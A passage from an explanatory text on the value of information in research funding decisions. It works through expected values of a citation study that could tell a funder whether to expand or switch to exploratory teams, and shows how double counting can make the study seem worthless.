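The citation study described earlier has a 29% chance of finding a clear rise in use. If it finds one, expanding is worth $15.9 million on average. If it doesn't, the funder should switch to exploratory teams, which are then worth $9.0 million. The average over both outcomes is $11.0 million, $2.1 million more than deciding now is worth. Knowing the phase for certain would add $4.8 million, the most any measurement could be worth here.

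A careful reading of a few hundred citations might cost $100,000, so this funder should pay for it. For a funder with $100,000 to give and the same proportions, the study would be worth only about $43,000, but several small funders could split the bill. The study also stops being worthwhile if waiting for it would destroy more than about a fifth of the value of the grants.

Measurement is also worth little if nobody will act on it. Sherwood and colleagues cite an estimate that halving the uncertainty in climate sensitivity would save $10 trillion on average, but only in an ideal world where governments responded with the best policies.

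Double counting can make a funder skip a study it needs. With the mistaken 17%, 81% and 2%, expanding seems worth $16.6 million and exploring $6.7 million. Expanding would stay ahead even if the citation study found no rise in use, so the study would appear to be worth nothing.
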